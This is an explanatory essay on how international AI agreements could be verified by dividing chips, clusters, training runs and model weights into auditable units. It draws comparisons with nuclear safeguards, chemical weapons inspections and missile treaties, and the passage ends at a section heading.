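# Verifying AI Compute Rules by Dividing Chips, Clusters and Model Weights into Auditable Units

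## What does it take to audit AI development unit by unit?

In AI compute verification, an outside party checks what someone has done with the computers that build and run AI systems. "Compute" means both computing power and the hardware that supplies it. The field is young. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, found only a handful of papers squarely on the subject between 2023 and 2025. Most proposals are designed for agreements between rival states, since neither side is likely to hold back its own AI if it cannot tell whether the other is doing the same. An inspector also needs something to count. An auditable unit is a bounded thing, such as a chip or a training run, that a party can declare and an inspector can identify, examine and check against records.

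Take a state that declares a data centre of 100,000 AI chips and says that the site only serves existing models to customers. A rival government wants proof. It may know the building from satellite pictures and have a fair idea of the number of chips, and still be no nearer an answer, because most chips that run AI models can also train new ones. MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods puts the claim in the operator's mouth: "I'm only using these chips for inference." (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit which thinks that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone.)

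The case is invented, but its scale is realistic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring device designed for sites of about this size that serve outside customers. Diplomatic agreements do not yet cover inspection. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military AI decisions, but neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

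### Chips, training runs and weights

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference, and analysts often express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total processing speed. A cluster is a group of chips networked closely enough to work on one task. A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters.

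FLOP counts the arithmetic operations a machine performs, and FLOP/s is the rate at which it performs them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates total FLOP by multiplying a chip's peak FLOP/s, its utilisation (the share of that peak it actually reaches), the seconds of activity and the number of chips. If each of a site's 100,000 chips peaks at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and runs at 40% of peak for 90 days, the site performs about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A rule can limit either a site's capacity in FLOP/s or the total FLOP it performs over a period, and an inspector would need different evidence for each.

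A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. A training run produces or changes weights. The chips pass data through the model, calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error (these corrections are the gradients), and exchange gradients to keep all working copies of the model identical. Inference uses a finished model to answer questions without changing its weights. Adjusting an existing model for a new purpose also counts as training, so a promise to do only inference rules that out too.

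Training a model produces far more network traffic than serving it to users. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per number, one round of gradients is about 1.34 terabytes, which each group of chips must send and receive about every ten seconds, or roughly 10¹¹ bytes per second. A 72-chip machine serving the same model to users needs about 10⁶ bytes per second, five orders of magnitude less. The rival government can look for this difference, though the estimates are rough and low-communication training (methods in which distant groups of chips rarely exchange data) narrows it.

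AI development needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as hardware, but hardware is the easiest place to start an audit. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are physical objects that suppliers can withhold and inspectors can count, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easily copied. Large-scale training is also hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025) adds that the compute behind frontier training had roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and that a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could try to account for electricity instead, but it has too many other uses.

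Sastry and colleagues also call computing power easy to measure, report and verify. That seems right for the number and speed of a site's chips, but too optimistic for what the chips have been doing. Baker and colleagues describe a large leap from locating a data centre to determining its use.

### The audit cycle

Nuclear inspectors have an established routine for a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Verification and other safeguards activities* likens it to a bank audit. The inspector compares a facility's books with the state's reports, then checks that the material is really there. An AI version would have five steps: declaring, identifying, inspecting, reconciling and resolving anomalies. The field calls the inspected party the "prover" and the inspecting party the "verifier".

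The prover declares which large clusters it owns and what it uses them for. Ownership is less sensitive, and even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Use is harder to declare because, in the scheme of Baker and colleagues, the declarations include model weights, training data, usage data and code, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. The verifier would therefore have to check them without reading them. One tool for this is a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint of the data that the prover hands over in advance, which keeps the data secret but prevents the prover from swapping it later.

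Identifying means matching entries in the declaration to real objects, down to the serial number of a chip in a particular rack. Inspectors then visit, count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. MIRI thinks they could begin this work almost immediately with current technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The survey cites an auditing framework by Miles Brundage and colleagues whose top level is meant to catch active deception through short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample hardware. Brundage and colleagues say this level is not yet feasible.

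The verifier reconciles the records by comparing the chips delivered with those present and those removed. In compute accounting, it also compares the computing that the site performed with the total of its declared work. A site that handles millions of requests a day has too many records to check in full, so the verifier checks a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of drawing at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching a prover who misreports one record in a thousand, regardless of how many records exist. The formula assumes that the verifier recognises any false record it checks, and that the prover committed to its records before learning which ones the verifier would draw. It does not cover work for which the prover kept no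 record.

According to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), an auditor cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether someone cheated, a stray particle flipped a bit or the checking software got an odd case wrong. Deterrence weakens if cheats can pass off their traces as malfunctions, but the agreement collapses under false alarms if the verifier treats every bug as a breach. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what its typical false alarms look like, and having both sides agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice. Baker and colleagues suggest that such steps might include a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks in one place, a temporary pause of a cluster or a partial penalty. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the agency has to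 address open anomalies before it draws a conclusion about a state.

### Five tests of a good unit

A unit works well in this cycle if it meets five criteria. It has a clear boundary, so that the two sides don't dispute what belongs in the declaration. It stays identifiable from one inspection to the next. Inspectors can measure its content. It is large enough to matter to the risk, so that inspectors don't spend their time on insignificant items. Finally, unit totals add up, so that a missing unit causes a discrepancy in the records.

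| Unit | Clear boundary | Lasting identity | Measurable content | Size that matters | Totals that add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Yes | Yes, if its serial number or built-in key is hard to forge | Speed yes, past work hardly | No | Yes |
| Cluster | Only while the cabling stays put | Weak | Capacity yes, past work in part | Yes | Yes, if no chip counts twice |
| Training run | Blurred | Only in records | FLOP, by estimate | Yes | Roughly |
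| Set of weights | Yes | Fragile | File size yes, abilities poorly | Yes | No |

The chip does well on every criterion except relevance. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and a single chip makes no difference at that scale. A cluster is big enough, but its boundary is unclear. If an operator moves a few thousand of its chips to another hall and connects them there, it is a matter of convention whether the old cluster has shrunk or a new one has appeared. Sastry and colleagues count even widely separated machines as one cluster if they work as a single system, which is sensible but does not make the boundary easier to draw.

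A training run is closer to what regulators worry about because it creates a new capability, but it may be over by the time an inspector arrives. The parties would also have to agree whether a run includes the failed attempts before it and the rounds of adjustment after it. All runs and inference together should add up to the computing that the site performed, but that total depends on an estimate of utilisation. In the 90-day example, an error of ten percentage points in utilisation amounts to nearly 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cryptographic commitment identifies a file of model weights exactly, but even slight further training changes the fingerprint, and copying the file uses up nothing that an auditor could find missing.

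So no single unit passes all five tests. A verifier would probably have to keep several sets of records and link them to show which chips formed each cluster, which cluster carried out each run, and which run produced each set of weights. A prover with something to hide would have good reason to target those links.

### The four subgoals

Baker and colleagues approach the problem from the side of the cheat and ask in how many ways a prover could break a rule on large-scale AI. They arrive at four claims that a verifier has to establish, which they label as subgoals. For the data centre with 100,000 chips they look like this:

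- Declared uses are accurate (1.A). If the state says that a certain model produced last week's answers, that model did produce them.
- Declared uses have the required properties (1.B). The model has, say, passed the safety tests that the agreement demands. A perfectly honest declaration can still describe a violation.
- Declared sites hide no other use (2.A). The chips are not also training a new model at night.
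- No large site is undeclared (2.B). The state has no second data centre elsewhere, and no large scattered stock of chips that it runs together.

If every declared use complies and there are no undeclared uses, then every use complies, so the list of subgoals is logically complete. But a prover that wants to cheat needs only one gap. If it faces a 95% chance of detection for misusing the declared site and a 20% chance for building a secret one, it will build the secret one, and the regime's real detection rate will be about 20% however good the inspectors at the declared site are. Baker and colleagues note an exception, in which a prover might spread small violations over several subgoals so that each stays below the threshold (the size above which a rule applies). They would set a lower threshold for each subgoal, perhaps half the overall figure, to leave a buffer.

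A verifier with a narrower question can skip some of this. 1.A and 2.A matter most for checking the claim that one particular site only does inference, and Cankaya and colleagues designed their device for those two. It fingerprints everything that enters and leaves the data centre, so that the verifier can later demand the data behind any fingerprint. They leave it to others to judge whether the declared work was permissible, and they exclude hidden sites. At the declared site, the device is meant to stop the results of secret work from getting out unnoticed, but it would not directly prevent the work itself.

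Opinions differ on how much of the programme is achievable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates for verification through mechanisms in the hardware itself, which ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The two findings are compatible because the Oxford conclusion does not depend on new chips. Baker and colleagues are hopeful about the long run, but they expect that provers could get around the technical methods until research advances substantially. They expect that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could offer some assurance sooner.

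### Keeping a rule and choosing a good one

Proof on all four counts would show the rival government that the state kept the rule, but not whether the rule was any good. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave that question open. A cap on training operations, or a maximum score on some test, may fail to capture an aim such as preventing harmful capabilities. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) say they would prefer a ban on dangerous AI development itself. They consider that intractable while people understand the dangers so poorly, so they settle for checking that nobody carries out large training runs.

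The substitute can miss violations. For example, all 100,000 chips might be doing inference, as declared, while their owner uses the model for fraud or a covert influence campaign. Cankaya regards the forbidden use of an approved model as the hardest violation to catch, and argues that totals such as training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, give too little information about it. The working paper instead proposes evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model. This would let a verifier screen for violations of almost any rule, but it would also capture the prover's activity much more thoroughly, and Cankaya explicitly asks readers whether the proposal is too ambitious.

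Some dangers also fall below any plausible compute threshold. Sastry and colleagues mention specialised military models that need little compute, and Baker and colleagues are not sure that a frontier model has to run at scale to do harm. A threshold also loses meaning over time, because chips get faster and algorithms get more out of each operation. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could keep a threshold fixed indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the newest capabilities while others prepare defences, and have the parties reassess the thresholds periodically.

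## How do nuclear, chemical and missile inspectors divide what they check?

Arms inspectors have been choosing units and thresholds since the 1960s. Nuclear inspectors track material from one measured zone to the next. Chemical inspectors visit factories that handle more than a set quantity of a listed substance. For about thirty years, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors counted each other's missiles individually. These methods differ mostly because the items being checked differ. Plutonium can stick to the inside of a pipe, which makes it harder to account for than missiles, and a factory that makes an ingredient of poison gas may sell it to legitimate customers.

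### Nuclear material and the balance equation

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and obtaining either is the hardest step in making one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives this as a major reason why the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrates on tracking material. Both metals are also rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, as set out in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, the IAEA's template for safeguards agreements.

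The IAEA divides nuclear material by place. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a material balance area as a zone where the operator can measure every transfer in or out and can determine the stock inside when necessary. A large plant may contain several. Material is measured at key measurement points, typically the inlets, outlets and stores, where it is in a form that can be weighed or sampled. Within each area, the operator keeps records by batch, which is a portion of material that a single set of measurements describes, such as one fuel assembly, a group of similar drums or a tank of liquid. No two batches in an area may carry the same identifier at the same time.

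The IAEA chooses an area's boundaries on practical grounds. It sizes each area according to how accurately it can account for the material in it. It uses walls and cameras to make sure that nothing bypasses the measurement points, and its safeguards agreement with Iran lists containment as a means of defining areas. It can merge several areas into one, even across separate sites. If a process step involves commercial secrets, the state can ask for a special area around it, presumably so that inspectors can measure what enters and leaves without watching what happens in between. Proposals for sealed-off enclosures of AI chips rest on much the same idea.

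From time to time, usually once a year, the operator takes stock and closes the balance:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

"Receipts" here covers every increase, including plutonium that a reactor has produced, and "shipments" covers every decrease, including measured waste and radioactive decay. If an area starts with 500 kg, receives 300 kg, ships 350 kg and ends with 447 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for.

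Whether a 3 kg discrepancy is alarming depends on the form of the material. If all of it is in fuel assemblies or other countable items, the discrepancy should be zero, and any other figure means someone made a mistake or took something. A plant that processes powders, liquids or gases rarely gets zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material stays in pipes and filters. The figure can even be negative, an apparent gain. Inspectors therefore compare it with the error they would expect from honest measurement.

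Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA's threshold is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which it can't rule out someone making a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Baker reports that critics think the real amounts could be between one-eighth and one-half as large.

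A hypothetical plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent reactor fuel. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 1% when such a plant closes its balance. This is 80 kg, or ten "significant quantities", the IAEA's measure of roughly enough material for one bomb. The 1% is a standard deviation, so errors of this size are routine. If the errors follow a normal distribution and inspectors set their alarm to go off one year in twenty at a plant with nothing missing, removing 8 kg raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. For a 95% chance of an alarm, roughly 263 kg would have to go missing, enough for more than thirty bombs.

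One remedy is to close the balance more often. On a month's throughput of about 670 kg, an error of 1% is less than 7 kg. But a monthly balance requires an estimate of the material inside running equipment. Inspectors also have to add up the monthly differences, because a thief can take a little each month. Random, independent errors partly cancel, leaving an uncertainty of about 23 kg over the year, but if the errors all come from one badly calibrated instrument, they add up and bring the uncertainty back to 80 kg.

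Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring the same material twice. An inspector verifies a drum of powder, closes it with a tamper-evident seal, and may leave a camera pointed at it. If neither shows tampering by the next visit, the old measurement still holds, as Baker explains. The seal in effect turns loose material into a countable item. Inspectors then quickly weigh or scan many containers to detect a large theft from a few, and closely examine a random sample to detect small thefts spread over many. The IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95% for the most sensitive material.

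Operators could evade these checks by overstating what they shipped or threw away, replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrowing material from another plant during the inspection. Borrowing would work just as well with AI chips if inspectors visited two data centres a week apart and could not tell one chip from another.

Nuclear inspection rules also account for how quickly material could be made into a bomb and how enriched it is, which bears on how one might set an AI threshold. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but would need one to three months if the plutonium were still in spent fuel, and three to twelve months if it started from low-enriched uranium. Inspections are more frequent where the conversion is faster. Different grades of material are compared in effective kilograms. For enriched uranium, this is the weight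 multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kg at 5% enrichment counts as 0.25 effective kilograms and 100 kg at 90% counts as 81. Reactors and processing plants always count as facilities, and any other location counts as one if it customarily uses more than one effective kilogram. Smaller holdings can be grouped into a catch-all area. H100-equivalents similarly put different chips on a common scale, but they weight chips by speed alone, so the most advanced chips don't get the extra weight that squaring gives highly enriched uranium.

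### Iraq and the missing half of the declaration

The balance equation covers only material recorded in the accounts. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had come close to making nuclear weapons by using secret facilities. Its declarations might have balanced perfectly even though they omitted those facilities.

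On paper, the agreement had always covered all of a state's nuclear material, but the IAEA concentrated on declared sites and had little power to go anywhere else. Baker cites experts who explain this gap by saying that negotiators around 1970 expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret facilities, and thought most states would find it too difficult to build a complete fuel cycle of their own.

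The IAEA now distinguishes between the correctness of a declaration and its completeness. In 1993 it began a programme to verify both, which led to the 1997 Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that most of the relevant countries have since adopted. The protocol requires states to report more kinds of places, including workshops that build centrifuges but hold no nuclear material, and mines. Inspectors can visit these sites, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can take swipe samples for traces of uranium or plutonium at almost any location in the country.

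Baker's review of the record suggests that states cheated where checks were weakest. No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, whereas Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities. Good accounting can sometimes expose hidden activity, as in North Korea, where the first inspections found that the state had processed more plutonium than it admitted. But the IAEA depends heavily on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look. For 2021, it reported that it was still evaluating possible undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The Additional Protocol has had few tests, since Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying one, and Iran disputes this.

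For AI, Baker and colleagues make the absence of large undeclared sites their fourth subgoal. An inspectorate that spent its whole budget counting chips in declared halls would repeat the 1970 mistake of focusing on what states had declared.

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers many chemicals that industry also uses for ordinary purposes. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. The convention starts with the facilities that handle it, because counting every kilogram in the world would be impractical.

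The Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex defines three nested levels. The smallest is a unit, the combination of equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical, such as a reaction vessel with its fittings. A plant is a relatively self-contained area, structure or building that contains one or more units. A plant site is one or more plants under a single operational control, together with shared infrastructure such as offices, laboratories and waste treatment. What counts as a site therefore depends partly on who manages it. This is relevant to data centres where one firm owns the building and another runs the chips.

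The convention sorts chemicals into schedules by danger and by how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains agents such as sarin, of which a country may hold no more than one tonne in total, and only for permitted purposes such as research and protection. For the other two schedules, the duty to declare begins at one annual quantity and routine inspection at a higher one:

| Chemicals | Declaration above | Inspection above |
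|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent (Schedule 2) | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Precursors in Schedule 2 | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3, including phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

A second threshold limits the inspectors' workload while giving them a picture of the smaller producers. The unit each threshold applies to also matters. For Schedule 3, the 30-tonne threshold applies to each plant, and the 200-tonne threshold applies to the whole declared site. On a literal reading, a site with ten plants each making 25 tonnes of a chemical would owe no declaration for it, although together they make 250 tonnes. An AI rule with a per-cluster threshold would invite the same kind of splitting, and would need a rule for adding clusters together.

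At a Schedule 2 site, chemical inspectors check that activity matches the declared levels, that nobody has diverted the listed chemicals and, above all, that no Schedule 1 chemical is present. Chemical inspectors do not usually try to account for every kilogram. The check for Schedule 1 chemicals is powerful because inspectors can settle it by testing a sample.

The European Union's emissions trading system is a civilian comparison. It counts by installation, which is a stationary technical unit together with any directly associated activities on the same site that could affect its emissions. An installation that burns fuel falls under the scheme when its total rated thermal input exceeds 20 megawatts. Operators must add their boilers together, though they can leave out those below 3 megawatts, so they can't avoid the threshold by splitting one large boiler into several medium ones. The Schedule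 3 threshold has no such adding-up rule. The operator usually calculates its emissions from the fuel it burned, an accredited verifier checks the annual report, and the operator surrenders one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent.

### Missiles, serial numbers and a factory fence

Missiles are easier to count because they are large, they stay in one piece, and measurement error does not affect the total. Three treaties took advantage of this. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, while START I (1991) and New START (2010) limited long-range nuclear weapons.

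Each side gave the other a list of the weapons that the treaty covered, with their types, dimensions and locations, and updated the list when it moved or destroyed any of them. Baker argues that the lists help even if a state lies, because the lie has to be specific. The Americans would have to know about a great many bases to disprove a national total from Russia, but if Russia gives a figure for every base, visiting one may be enough to expose a false figure.

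Some of these treaties used serial numbers to identify individual missiles, which made it harder to replace a missile with a substitute. Inspectors checked the lists on site, mostly by counting and with simple tools such as tape measures. Annual quotas ranged from 10 to 28 inspections. Inspectors visited only declared facilities. Each side relied on its own satellites and radars (known as national technical means), and presumably on spies, to find anything hidden.

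Governments set quotas of this kind on political grounds. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither figure came from a technical expert. Each was a government's judgment of how much uncertainty it could accept. The talks did not produce a complete ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

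START I and New START counted missile warheads differently. START I used complex rules that assigned each type of missile a set number of warheads, whatever it actually carried. Under New START, inspectors directly counted the warheads on individual missiles, with covers over the warheads to hide design details. The newer method is more accurate but requires closer access to the weapon. People writing a rule on AI chips would face a similar choice between assuming every chip runs at its maximum speed and measuring what it does.

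The most elaborate arrangement was at Votkinsk, a Soviet missile factory where about thirty American inspectors lived beside the fence for thirteen years. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the inspectors watched every truck leaving the gate to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk was difficult to monitor because it still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled the SS-20's.

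The solution was to inspect the boundary instead of the factory. According to Baker, objects large enough to hold a banned item could leave only through designated gates, or portals, and with advance notice. Monitors measured or weighed these objects and X-rayed them where necessary. A fence with its own monitoring system, or cameras and motion detectors, covered the rest of the perimeter. The inspectors never entered the plant, so the Soviets could keep its working methods secret. Cankaya and colleagues propose a similar approach for data centres, using a device that fingerprints everything that crosses the site's boundary. But the missile monitors could ignore small parcels because a missile has a minimum size, while model weights fit on a few disks. New START dropped portal monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and had not proved very useful.

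Some missiles travel on heavy trucks or trains, and counting them is of little use if the owner can move them from one base to the next ahead of the inspectors. Article VI of START I therefore required road-mobile launchers to be based in restricted areas of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. Launchers could leave for purposes such as exercises and maintenance, but the owner had to report movements and keep its list of locations current. Baker also mentions rules against hiding mobile missiles under nets, limits on the number and size of buildings at a base, and displays in which the owner opened roofs so that satellites could see inside. To make data centres in shipping containers countable, a rule might likewise have to restrict where they can be.

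The treaty allowed either side to disperse its forces in a crisis and suspend most of the verification system, because neither was willing to make its missiles easy targets for the sake of an inspection. This was meant to be rare. States might well want a similar exemption for military computing.

None of the three treaties is in force. START I expired in 2009. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of secretly developing and testing a missile the treaty banned. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring had been adequate, so the treaty seems to have failed for reasons other than poor detection. New START's inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, cites the failure to renew it as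 a sign that such agreements depend on political conditions that may not last.

### Who inspects, and how intensively?

In April 2026, Wan and colleagues took part in a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament in Sweden. About sixty arms control professionals, students and early-career researchers used the centre's database of arms control agreements to look for lessons for AI. The results are quick analyses rather than finished studies, but they include figures on questions that people usually argue from a few famous examples.

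In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that the number of parties to an agreement largely predicts who does the inspecting. The data cover 99 verification mechanisms in agreements made between 1959 and 2015 (one team counts 31 agreements and another 33). In bilateral agreements, the parties inspect each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more members, the parties inspect each other under 53% of mechanisms, bodies created by the treaty inspect under 26%, and existing outside organisations inspect under 21%.

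Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer a sensible explanation for why treaties with many members use a neutral secretariat. Two countries can organise mutual visits, but a hundred countries would need thousands of separate arrangements, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as hostile propaganda. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 inspectors, and the IAEA carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. These institutions also use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. But all ten clauses in the data that protect national satellites and sensors from interference, and all seven bans on concealment, come from bilateral treaties.

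Institutions do more of the checking when someone suspects a breach. Chennery and colleagues report that institutions conduct 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the database, although they account for only 21% of all mechanisms. Institutions also tend to get access to whole areas, while the parties to a bilateral treaty get a closer look at individual items. This fits the nuclear and missile cases above, but 13 challenge verifications is a small sample. The 99 mechanisms are also not independent, since one treaty can contribute many of them with the same inspectors.

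For AI, Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral oversight between governments and laboratories and build towards an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation for any multilateral treaty. It would monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services continuously and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Anomalies in computing would also trigger challenge inspections automatically, because states have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

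Wan and colleagues tried to measure how intensive each verification regime is with a score from 0 to 100 that combines six variables: the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors, whether inspections happen automatically, provisions for national technical means, and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover. START I scores highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84, the INF Treaty at 53.74 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran at 48.82. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, scores 18.82. Treaties on high-risk weapons average 13.97 points more than those on low-risk ones, but with many exceptions, and the team thinks political circumstances explain them better than the danger of the weapons does.

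The ranking depends on weights the team chose, with the number of mechanisms and the depth of access counting most. Users of the team's online tool can change these weights. I would not read much into small differences.

New START replaced START I's many types of inspection with two more extensive ones, so it will tend to score lower on a scale that gives more points for more mechanisms.

### Does the comparison with AI hold?

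Baker argues that the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI training would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control managed, provided that researchers develop secure ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them and that states start with a modest system they can expand later. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, and Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be similar or lower. The strongest nuclear systems also grew out of weaker ones, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. But Baker's argument depends on verification mechanisms built onto the chips, which still need research, and Baker thought in 2023 that states would probably tolerate less cost and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons.

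The physical comparison is weaker. A chip is equipment, like a centrifuge, rather than material being processed, like plutonium. Inspectors can learn what a centrifuge has been doing from the uranium that enters and leaves it, or from particles on nearby surfaces, but computation leaves no such residue. Inspectors can count chips as they count fuel assemblies, with an expected discrepancy of zero, but the count establishes only computing capacity. Measuring the computation chips perform is more like measuring plutonium in a processing plant, where every total has some error.

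A second difficulty is that the same item can have both permitted and forbidden uses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. This slightly overstates the difference, because the older regimes have always dealt with dual-use materials such as phosgene and reactor fuel. But those regimes have a measurable line between the permitted and the forbidden, while nobody has a comparable test for whether a model's abilities are dangerous. Uranium, for example, counts as highly enriched from 20%, and inspectors can test a sample for sarin.

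Model weights are the hardest to fit into the balance equation, which assumes that material doesn't multiply by itself. Nuclear accounts allow for production because reactors make plutonium, but that takes uranium and a running reactor, and inspectors can estimate the amount from the reactor's power. Copying a model's weights needs no such inputs and leaves the original in place, so the accounts show no shortfall.

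Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject this approach, calling it a category error to apply "count-and-cap verification logic" to AI, which they regard as a general-purpose capability. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change in any inventory. They also think that computing time, weights, engineers and electricity are all unsuited to inspections or ceilings, and that China would cheat on any treaty while the United States obeyed it. They disclose that Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing the inventory argument, which they then edited. The argument is still a good one against trying to detect misuse by counting machines.

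The objection is less convincing against counting chips. Dodge and Hochberg want strict export controls on the whole supply chain, including chips already in circulation, which a government can hardly enforce without knowing where the chips are. They could correctly reply that export controls need no cooperation from the adversary, but that is an objection to trusting China, not to using chips as the unit. Daley places large training clusters somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to distinguish and observe, and fermenters, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Large clusters are hard to hide, like silos, but an outside observer cannot see what they are used for, which is also true of fermenters.

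Nuclear inspectors already have the administrative tools for such a count. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 of the IAEA's tools. The counterpart of the itemised list that nuclear facilities submit would be a confidential inventory of each data centre's chips, servers, memory and networking equipment. Krawec rates its present feasibility as low, because no central body has the power to demand it. A public database of news, patents and shipping records is rated highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission.

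AI inspection would still differ in staffing and speed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI developers. This gap matters more for judging what a model can do than for checking serial numbers. They also note that the chemical convention's 1997 procedures have largely lasted, whereas AI capabilities change within 6 to 24 months, so an AI inspectorate would have to revise its procedures continually.

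Daley worries mainly that better verification can make agreement harder. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, inspectors may want to know how a state connects its chips, how heavily it uses them and where its bottlenecks are, all of which would interest a rival's military planners. The inspected state then restricts access, opponents of the treaty cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more, and their demand revives the fear of spying. Daley proposes testing in advance what each monitoring method reveals beyond whether the state complied, and letting the inspected party check what the inspectors collected and kept. The IAEA's special balance areas around secret process steps are a modest precedent, although IAEA inspectors have the advantage that they can weigh what comes out.

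## Should the unit be a chip, a cluster or a data centre?

A rule on AI hardware must specify whether it counts chips, clusters or data centres. The five tests showed that a single chip is too small to matter and that a cluster has no clear boundary. A data centre has walls and an address, though it may contain several clusters or only part of one.

Most of the recent proposals use more than one of these units. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Seven include a register of chip locations and seven would send inspectors to sites, but only three limit the speed of a cluster or site. One of those three, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a full draft treaty from a team at MIRI. Under it, a coalition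 led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it could be built safely. States would register chips, apply the limit to clusters and inspect buildings. The team concedes that governments lack the will to sign such a treaty today, and describes its numbers as best guesses.

### Following a chip from factory to scrap

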